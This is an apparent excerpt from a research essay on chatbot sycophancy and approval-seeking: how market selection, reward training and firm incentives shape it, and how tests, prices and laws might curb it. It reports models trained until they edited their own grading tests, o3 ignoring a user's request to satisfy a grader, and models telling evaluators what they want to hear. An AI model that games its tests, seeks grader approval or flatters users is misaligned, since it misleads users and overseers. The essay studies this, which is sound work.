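Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems until they cheated by editing the tests that graded them. The original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its coding style toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, while the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests, though to very different degrees.

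Approval-seeking toward users may be harder to detect. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders or users. The test generally identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing version appeared to favor the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its role least well. The original model also leaned toward the grader, though training did move it toward users. The method could therefore miss a drive to please users in a commercial chatbot.

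The main finding is also limited to one training run and mostly to short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may follow simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble its training. Their test also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, as the Schemers do in Cotra's analogy.

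In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in another open model, Olmo 3, by comparing versions from before and after the training stage that rewards answers a program can check. The effect did not appear. Yang and colleagues had found that the same stage made Olmo 3 agree more often with opinions users had just stated. If the two analyses used comparable versions, sycophancy rose without any detectable rise in reward-seeking, as one would expect if the stage strengthened a habit of agreeing. But vigji did the work during a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model may mean only that the setup was poor.

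### Why varied training might favor approval-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking what the grader rewards helps in almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

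A simplified example shows how training in more environments can favor a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards over habits suited to one environment. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, split evenly among its environments, and each step adds 0.02 to the strength of whatever behavior earned the reward, measured on a natural-log scale. The general strategy gains strength in every environment, for a total of 20 points. But it starts out a million times less likely than each habit, which puts it 13.8 points behind, so it ends 6.2 points above where the habits started. With two environments, each habit gains 10 points and remains stronger than the general strategy. With five, each habit gains only 4, and the general strategy ends up stronger.

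A toy model in *Physics of RL*, an essay on the emergence of reward-seeking, behaves similarly. Even if reward-seeking reasoning starts out rarer, enough extra variety in training makes it dominant, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law.

The example is generous to the general strategy, because it assumes that training reinforces a very rare strategy as readily as a common one. In practice, training can't reinforce what the model hardly ever tries. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a formula from population genetics to predict how behaviors would change during reinforcement learning. If π is the share of answers that show a behavior and *g* is its advantage in reward, the logarithm of its odds, *L*, changes at the rate

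dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behavior found in 1% of answers gains about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. Variety also favors every general skill, including careful reasoning, so it doesn't single out approval-seeking.

Selection also can't act on a motive that never affects an answer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In its simulations, a trait linked to reward could not spread if no output displayed it. Approval-seeking likewise spreads only where it produces higher-rated answers than habit does, or where it accompanies something else that raises ratings, such as better reasoning.

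### What the market's signal can train

Meta's experiment with hearts showed that user ratings can change a model's style within days. But Meta pooled its users' reactions, so the model was judged on a steady average of their tastes. This rewards a good fixed style, and perhaps some habits that depend on the topic, but gives the model little reason to work out who is judging.

Release decisions carry far less information than user ratings. Picking the best of ten candidates conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so five such choices in a year convey at most 17 bits. A million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could convey up to a million bits, though noise and repetition reduce that a great deal. Seventeen bits are enough to favor one existing model over another, but hardly enough to build the skill of modeling evaluators. A/B tests and customers who switch firms can therefore spread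 an approval-seeking model that other training has produced, but are unlikely to create one.

Users ask about everything from tax to heartbreak, but their approval may also vary less as a training signal than that range suggests. If most people like warmth and mild agreement, one style will do well on nearly every subject. Automatic graders for coding differ more from task to task, since one may run hidden tests while another checks a report, so working out what the grader rewards is more useful there. User ratings would do more to select for a drive for approval if firms trained on each person's reactions separately. They would also do more if firms added them to training that already used many other graders, because each new evaluator increases the advantage of a strategy that works on all of them.

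Users might even select against some reward-seeking models. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked o3 for an odd number while visible data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately ignored the request. A customer would notice that at once and might switch to a rival. Reward-seeking would be more likely to persist if it were a hidden shortcut, or if the model treated the customer as its grader.

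Researchers could test this directly with Meta's three versions, which were trained with different weights on hearts. They could give one copy of each version documents claiming that users give hearts to one kind of answer but say on reflection that another kind helps them more, and give a second copy documents with the two kinds swapped. If the versions trained with more weight on hearts shifted further toward whichever kind was said to earn them, that would be evidence that user ratings can train approval-seeking. If all three responded equally to the documents but their tone still grew warmer with the weight on hearts, the ratings would have taught only a style or a habit.

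## Which changes would weaken the selection

The commercial-choice view implies that firms can undo what they have tuned. Firms control what they reward in training and which versions they release, but they have less control over what customers notice, where their revenue comes from and what their rivals do.

### Correcting the score

A firm can give user signals less weight on its own. Meta's experiment shows that this changes a model's tone, since the versions trained on hearts became more cheerful than the one that wasn't. But in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began, so a firm would also have to change its fine-tuning data. User signals also carry information about quality, which a firm loses by ignoring them.

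The firm could instead keep the signals and subtract the flattery. In the earlier example, a firm builds ten versions of its chatbot and ships the one with the highest satisfaction score, S = q + 0.5a, where *q* is quality and *a* is agreeableness. Suppose it also runs a sycophancy test with the result T = a + e, where the error *e* varies as much between versions as agreeableness does. It now ships the version with the highest

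S − 0.5T = q + 0.5a − 0.5(a + e) = q − 0.5e

Agreeableness cancels out, so on average it stops growing. The test's errors weaken selection for quality, but no more than agreeableness did, and the average winner still gains 1.38 in quality per round. After three rounds, user benefit is 4.13 instead of 2.00.

However, the correction slows the rise in the satisfaction score from 1.72 to 1.38 per round. After three rounds, the firm scores 4.13 and a rival that made no correction scores 5.16, although the rival's users are only half as well off. A single firm can make the correction, but it will lose customers if they choose by satisfaction.

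A sycophancy test that can block a launch has a similar effect, because it rules out the most flattering versions. OpenAI promised such tests after withdrawing its April 2025 update, and GPT-5 later gave far fewer sycophantic replies on the company's own prompts. But a firm can reduce the sycophancy it tests for and leave other kinds in place. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers open-ended personal advice.

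Longer-run measures would bring the score closer to user benefit, but only if they cover more than people's use of the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms users' views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and reports that the effect in its title developed over time. Thumbs ratings would miss this harm, and if people turned from their friends to the chatbot, their return visits might even be counted as a success.

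A firm could keep some consenting users on a less agreeable version for several months, then ask how their decisions and relationships had turned out. The answers would arrive too slowly to train on, but managers could use them to choose between versions and to decide how far to trust quicker signals. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for AI companies, including whether they have A/B-tested the effect of sycophantic behavior on growth, retention and paid subscriptions. A firm with those results would know how many users and how much revenue it would lose by making its model less sycophantic.

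Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes 17 steps, including separating revenue decisions from safety decisions and tying executives' pay to safety. It considers firms unlikely to take these steps on their own, because the steps may conflict with how the firms make money.

### Scores that customers can compare

Independent published scores could help a firm whose model flatters less win customers, but existing tests give conflicting results. SycEval and ELEPHANT can rank Gemini at opposite extremes without either being wrong, because a model can resist pushback on facts and still take the user's side in a quarrel. Ye and colleagues note that developers now train models to resist factual pushback, while training may reward giving in during emotional conversations.

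Research also covers the types of sycophancy unevenly. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, and only one with quieter deference to a person's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work. Method matters too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and the concern that researchers usually rely on automatic judges that nobody has checked against human opinion.

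The same model can score differently for sycophancy depending on how researchers reach it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models through their APIs, which developers use, and through the consumer apps. They gave the models posts by people whom Reddit voters had blamed, and checked whether each model validated the poster, softened criticism or accepted the poster's account. They also used pairs of posts that told one conflict from both sides, and counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both narrators of blame. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic results across these four behaviors.

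| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude | 45.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek | 68.3 | 60.5 |

Claude was the least sycophantic through the API but came third in the apps, behind Gemini and DeepSeek. The combined figures hide large differences between behaviors. DeepSeek cleared both narrators of blame in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% in its app. Some of the validation may have been ordinary kindness. Still, Klem and Peters cite a review that found 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs, so published scores often don't measure the product most people use.

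A more useful score would report each behavior separately and test the consumer app. One firm can't provide this, because customers need the same test for its rivals. Outside researchers can, as Klem and Peters did without the firms' help. Their work shows that such comparisons are feasible, but it doesn't show that customers would act on them. Firms care about public rankings, and Arena's sentiment control has shown that a ranking can correct for tone. Firms would also be tempted to game a prominent score. Testing the live app would at least prevent them from submitting a special version, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

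### What each kind of revenue rewards

Advertising seems the most likely source of pressure to flatter, because a firm can show more ads to people who talk to its chatbot for longer. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads reward firms for getting users to stay longer and return often, whereas the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in making this argument.

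OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not change the chatbot's answers. A Filipino version of the page, *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), reports that in March the company saw no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Those measures are OpenAI's own, and users could keep trusting a chatbot that had become more flattering.

Economic models suggest that advertising also gives firms a reason to protect quality. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the best policy is to show an ad only when it earns more immediately than an ad-free answer would earn over time by keeping users and turning them into subscribers. Ji and colleagues model a monopolist whose better answers make its ads more valuable. In their model, a moderate cap on advertising can serve consumers better than either no limit or a ban, because ad revenue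 pays for service to people who would otherwise get none. Neither model includes sycophancy, so neither shows how advertising affects it.

A flat monthly subscription gives a firm less reason to prolong conversations, since each extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue. But the firm still needs customers to renew, and some of the people most attached to GPT-4o were ChatGPT subscribers. Klem and Peters's figures also give little support to the idea that avoiding ads is enough. OpenAI, which sells ads, and Anthropic, which argues against them, both had apps about 18 points more sycophantic than their APIs. A comparison of two companies can't isolate the effect of advertising, and the researchers could not tell which features of the apps caused the gap. Consumer products may reward agreeableness more than sales to developers do, however firms fund them, though DeepSeek's results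 are evidence against this.

Business customers reward accuracy when they check the work, but they can also miss errors that fit what they already believe, as the tests on financial questions showed. A firm can decide on its own to pursue these customers. But if it neglects consumers to do so, more agreeable rivals can win them, and competition in that market continues to select for approval-seeking models.

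New York has changed the incentives for every firm at once, at least for young users. In October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate 2026), forbids companion chatbots to engage in "flattery or sycophancy" unless the operator has established that the user is not a minor, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It defines neither word, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that vague categories could complicate enforcement. California's new law requires independent audits of chatbots' risks to children, and firms there could also face liability for failing to act on signs of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It is too early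 to know whether either law reduces flattery.

### Raising the cost of flattery

In the two-firm game, raising the trust cost of flattery from 5 points to 12 makes staying plain the better choice for both firms. Their managers care only about their own payoffs at either cost, so nobody has to become more virtuous. The cost can be written as

c = d × L

where *d* is the share of customers who discover the flattery and *L* is the loss if all of them did. Suppose *L* is 25 points. If a fifth of customers notice, the cost is 5. If 48% notice, it is 12.

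The choice changes when the cost reaches 10, and several modest measures can together raise it that far. Published tests that increased *d* from 20% to 30% would raise the cost to 7.5, and adding an expected fine worth 3 points would raise it to 10.5. Neither measure would be enough by itself.

Some evidence suggests that users punish flattery when they notice it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some people who had noticed it stopped using any AI for emotional matters, not just the chatbot that had flattered them. If the rival suffers half of the loss of trust, the total penalty for flattery must exceed 20 points before a firm does better by avoiding it. A firm can't raise its own penalty enough to restrain its rivals, so this change depends mostly on testers, journalists and lawmakers.

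### Agreeing on a limit

Firms could also agree to limit flattery together. A joint limit removes the fear of being the only firm that doesn't flatter, which would be left with 40 points. But firms would still be tempted to cheat. If flattery loses a firm 5 points in trust, a firm that breaks the agreement gets 55 points instead of 50, so the agreement needs a penalty that cancels this gain.

Firms that compete repeatedly can supply the penalty themselves. Suppose that after any breach both go back to flattering for good, and that each firm values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement earns 50 every round, while breaking it earns 55 once and 45 from then on. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones discounted, keeping it is at least as good if

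50 ≥ 55(1 − δ) + 45δ

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.5. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the breach, *δ* has to be at least 0.71, because the cheater collects 55 twice. Reliable sycophancy tests would therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as helping customers choose. Firms would first have to settle on one, though, and the existing tests rank their products differently.

Competition law may prevent AI firms from agreeing on a joint limit, since it restricts agreements between rivals about what they sell. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because it would endanger public safety. AI firms would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint limit by saying that competition makes chatbots worse. European regulators have sometimes been more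 receptive. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. A limit set by lawmakers would avoid much of the legal risk, though firms would have less say in it.

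## Does the commercial explanation lower concern or raise it?

A firm can make its chatbot flatter less by changing how it scores, tests and sells it. On the commercial-choice view this is reassuring, because a trait that firms control seems to reveal little about what AI systems will aim at as they become more capable. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms can adjust how agreeable their models are.
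2. They set agreeableness where it pays.
3. So a sycophantic model reflects a firm's choice.
4. So sycophancy is weak evidence about the goals that arise in capable AI systems.

Many writers accept the first three steps. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times goes further and calls sycophancy a core feature, "not a bug", that companies built in deliberately to increase use and revenue. Jasmine Sun gives the clearest version on jasmi.news, writing after the GPT-4o episode. Sun calls sycophancy an alignment problem, "but not at the model level", since OpenAI could make GPT-4o less obsequious and eventually did. Sun sees the conflict as one between the company's product goals and safety, and between what users say they want and what they click on.

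That comes close to the fourth step, but Sun ends up more worried about AI because people have failed to design social media feeds they are happy with. Sun also expects bad incentives to do serious damage well before models develop goals of their own. Goedecke worries about the incentives too. Conlon and Schwardmann are more reassuring, but about users' decisions rather than models' goals.

### How far firms control the setting

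The first step holds up well on current models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user press each of eight models for a favored answer over five exchanges. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. An automatic judge scored the models separately for sycophancy (giving in without good reason or praising too much) and coldness (ignoring or distorting what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances).

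The researchers ran every model with a baseline system prompt and with one that told it to put accuracy first. They also tested four models with a balanced prompt that asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that two of these four models failed.

| Model | Fault | Baseline prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sycophantic | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
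| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cold | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sycophantic | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cold | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 or less |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the sycophancy, and the balanced prompt did so without making the models colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows what a determined firm could achieve on this test, and the prompt may work less well elsewhere. They note that nobody has established a reliable way to remove sycophancy during training.

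These results count against a rival explanation, that sycophancy comes from strange drives that training gives models without any developer intending it. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for this in August 2025 on the grounds that AI companies had tried to stop sycophancy and failed. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", yet ChatGPT was still flattering people months later. The page also predicts that companies will eventually suppress the visible behavior and leave its cause in place, so later success at reducing sycophancy doesn't refute this explanation.

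*Institutional AI* (2026) likewise describes sycophancy as approval-seeking that models learn from preference training, and says it needs "objective-level fixes rather than better instructions". Instructions evidently have a large effect, which shows that a firm controls the behavior but leaves its cause open. An approval-seeking model would also obey a prompt that revealed what its evaluator now wanted, just as one version of o3 became mostly honest after reading that its grader rewarded honesty.

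The control may also be less precise than it looks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that prompts that made models defer less to users also made them revise their answers less in response to well-supported information. The two drops were correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, however, every model updated whenever the user supplied good evidence, perhaps because that evidence was too clear to miss. Where the evidence is less clear, a firm that turns sycophancy down may get a more stubborn model.

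### Whose choice it is

Firms make their models as agreeable as their measurements suggest is profitable, and those measurements can be wrong, as they were for OpenAI's April 2025 update. But some of the tuning was a direct response to customers. Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, an industry insider, on the launch of a memory feature that built a profile of each user. The developers meant to let people read and edit their profiles, but entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" upset people, so the developers hid the profiles. Parakhin says this led to "extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

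Some firms may flatter users more deliberately than others. In a later post, Goedecke writes that OpenAI's incentives pulled it toward sycophancy by accident, while xAI's Grok, with its new "companions" mode, "is doing it on purpose". By September 2026, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic and the coldest of the eight models Pulipaka and colleagues tested, although their test doesn't cover relationships that last many sessions.

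A firm can also end up with a sycophantic model without anyone there choosing that trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a common kind of preference training that uses pairs of answers. The model picked up sycophantic agreement from the "teacher" models that supplied the data, even when the data were neutral. In such a case, the firm chooses only to leave the trait in place. That choice explains why the trait persists, but the fourth step of the argument depends on why training produced it.

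### Evidence about the past and a forecast

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth answers only one of two questions: how much sycophancy reveals about training in general, and whether the next model will be sycophantic too. A made-up example shows how they differ.

Let E be the hypothesis that training tends to produce approval-seeking whatever firms choose, and suppose E starts with a probability of 0.3. Commercial pressure to flatter has a probability of 0.5, independent of E. A model is sycophantic with probability 0.9 if E is true or if there is pressure, and with probability 0.1 if neither holds. At least one of them holds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the chance of a sycophantic model is

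0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62

Seeing one raises the probability of E to

0.3 × 0.9 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

Now we learn that the pressure exists. Given that pressure, a sycophantic model was 90% likely whether or not E is true, so seeing one is no longer evidence for E, and the probability of E returns to 0.30. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and it is the sound part of the commercial-choice argument. If we had learned instead that there was no pressure, the probability of E would have risen to 0.79.

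The forecast moves the other way. While the pressure lasts, the next model has a 0.9 chance of being sycophantic. If the pressure disappeared, the chance would be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Learning about the commercial pressure therefore makes sycophancy weaker evidence for E and gives us more reason to expect sycophancy to continue. The second effect is small if we have already seen one sycophantic model, since that alone puts the probability that the next one will be sycophantic at 0.85. We mostly learn from the commercial explanation what would have to change for sycophancy to stop.

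Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | E after seeing sycophancy | E after learning of pressure | Next model sycophantic, pressure lasts | Next model sycophantic, pressure gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| E starts at 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Pressure has a prior of 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Pressure alone produces sycophancy 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
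| Sycophancy appears half the time with neither cause | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The row with a prior of 0.95 is probably the most realistic about pressure, since hardly anyone doubted that chatbot firms wanted users. In that row, sycophancy barely raises the probability of E, so the commercial explanation has almost no increase to reverse. The row with weak pressure shows that explaining away works fully only if pressure produces sycophancy as reliably as E does. In the last row, sycophancy often continues after the pressure has gone, which fits evidence from Yang and colleagues that open models pick up most of their sycophancy before preference training.

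E also isn't the only route to an approval-seeking model, because the pressure itself might produce one. Let *q* be the chance that it does so when E is false. Once we know about the pressure, the chance that the model is approval-seeking is

0.3 + 0.7q

This probability is 0.37 if *q* is 0.1 and 0.44 if *q* is 0.2. Learning about the commercial pressure would make approval-seeking more likely than it seemed after seeing sycophancy alone only if *q* were above about 0.71, and the experiments on user feedback give no evidence for a figure that high. So the commercial explanation lowers this particular concern. But it can't bring the probability below 0.3, where it stood before any sycophancy was observed, so people who were already worried then have no reason to worry less than they did.

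### Four objections to the market-selection reply

Every consumer product has to please its buyers, which is a fair reason not to be alarmed by mild flattery. But a chatbot composes a new answer for each person, so it could treat its evaluators differently from everyone else, unlike a chocolate bar, which has the same recipe for a customer and a food inspector. People also rely on chatbots to judge their plans and quarrels, so a pleasing answer can damage the judgment they would need to notice the flattery.

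Social media is a closer comparison. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that consumers have entrenched media built for engagement despite its costs, and would select against AI designed to serve their better aims. It replies that the costs of flattering AI, such as eroded trust in institutions, could create pressure for new norms and rules. New York's law on companion chatbots shows that this can happen, though Sun's example of social media feeds suggests that it can take a long time.

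Others object that a market failure is not misalignment. Sun quotes Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, a flattering chatbot is aligned with its operator if the operator is a firm that wants flattery. Sun describes Grok, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as aligned with its owner, Elon Musk, but not with the people asking.

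The weight of this objection depends partly on the definition of alignment. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), researchers use the word for different ideals that can conflict. Reducing sycophancy might count as protecting people's influence over society, but someone with the same aim could object to letting AI systems and their developers override what users want, because that concentrates power. Even on Christiano's narrower definition, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o is a poor example of an aligned model. The market explains why OpenAI released it, but it flattered people in ways that OpenAI had not intended and that its published rules discouraged.

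A third objection is that a firm that can adjust a trait still controls it. That is true of traits the firm notices and can afford to change. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a firm that tested only single answers would miss most of them. Firms can also interpret the same event differently. Newgas writes in *Adam Newgas's Shortform* that OpenAI could learn from the GPT-5 backlash either that sycophancy is terrifying and should be avoided, or that a model's popularity depends heavily on it. The firm controls the trait in both cases, but the second lesson would lead it to increase sycophancy.

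The most serious objection is that selecting models for their answers does not necessarily select for their motives. This is largely right, since users' choices can spread an approval-seeking model that other training has produced but are unlikely to create one. In the probability example, this objection corresponds to a low *q*.

### Whether more capable models would flatter less

There is a formal reason to expect approval-seeking to grow as models improve, which makes the commercial-choice view less comforting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) models a system that earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's opinion and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes "learnable mistakes", meaning that the system's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will believe. In those cases, a fully capable system gives the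 evaluator's mistaken answer because that earns the most reward.

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 answers and is mistaken about 10 of the questions. A weak model knows the right answer to 60% of the questions and can't predict the mistakes. If it answers honestly, it scores 54, which is 60% of the 90 questions the evaluator judges correctly. A strong model that knows everything scores 90 if it answers honestly and 100 if it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Knowing more accounts for 36 of the 46 points between the weak model's score and 100. But once a model knows everything, it can raise its score only by giving false answers that please the evaluator.

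Evaluators may also miss more as models improve. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes that evaluation never covers more of an answer's quality as models become more capable, because their work gets longer and more complicated while the evaluator's signal stays the same size. This can happen without any scheming by the model. But it is an assumption, and firms can pay for better evaluation, including evaluation by more capable AI.

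On the other hand, a capable model can offer more real help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) sets out this case by analogy: a good analyst who can tell signal from noise in data may also be able to tell a relevant argument from mere pressure, and a conclusion firmly based on evidence is harder to dislodge. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, model quality mattered more to users than flattery. GPT-5.2 also moved people away from their first leanings at least as much as GPT-4o did, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

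Tests of resistance to pressure don't clearly favor either side. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 100 hard mathematics problems that came with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint 8 times and the much older GPT-3.5 never did, apparently because GPT-3.5 couldn't construct a plausible argument for the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24% to 32% of the time. GPT-5.1 also solved 76% of the hard problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5, so a user would still have been far better off with the newer model.

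*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave in to pressure 18.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 13.0%. However, GPT-4.1 already tended to accept almost any statement as true, so it had little room left to give in. Across the study's six models, this initial tendency barely predicted how often a model gave in (a correlation of −0.16, p = 0.77).

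The larger worry about capability is that skillful flattery is harder to notice. Goedecke argues that people turned on GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was bad at flattery, with praise too heavy to believe, and not because they dislike flattery in general. In the two-firm game, the penalty for flattery depends on how many customers discover it. A model that worked out how much praise each person would believe might greatly lower that number. The same model could also give better advice, and users would have trouble telling whether the advice or the flattery had pleased them.

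### Gradual disempowerment

A broader argument doesn't depend on models having bad motives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be somewhat prosperous. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that dependence would weaken, much as it does in states funded by oil. Competition would push firms and governments to hand more decisions to AI, and rivals would displace those that refused.

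One of the paper's six core claims, which applies directly to flattery, is that where a social system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did. Kulveit and colleagues note that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and they expect AI to find psychological weaknesses faster. They also point out that AI can readily supply unlimited affection and patience, which most people can't get from others. In the past, a culture that badly harmed its members tended to die out with them, but that limit would no longer apply if AI systems could spread the culture themselves.

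Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because society can drift away from human interests while every system does what its designers specified. They use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy, satisfies what people want. If they are right, even proof that firms chose sycophancy wouldn't settle how much to worry, because the drift they describe consists of such choices.

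Chatbot flattery fits only part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper's central mechanism is that people stop being needed, whereas the chatbot market still depends on people's reactions. The problem in that market is that these reactions are a poor guide to what benefits people. The two problems could be connected, since people who get their advice from flattering chatbots may become worse at voting, buying and complaining. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and no study has measured that effect.

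In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out the negative feedback that has often redirected technologies, such as public alarm, political conflict and organized resistance. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because losses of influence in one area spread to others, as when companies use their economic power to shape policy and public opinion.

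*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes when selection by people would keep AI aligned with them. It starts from Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat humans kindly because their existence depends on ours. Aligned behavior spreads if AI systems need people to restore them after failures, and if people are more likely to restore the aligned ones. The first condition weakens as AI systems become more autonomous and can maintain themselves.

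Today's chatbots clearly meet the first condition, since a model disappears when its developer switches it off. It is less clear that they meet the second. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the most flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and four months later protests from paying customers led it to bring GPT-4o back.
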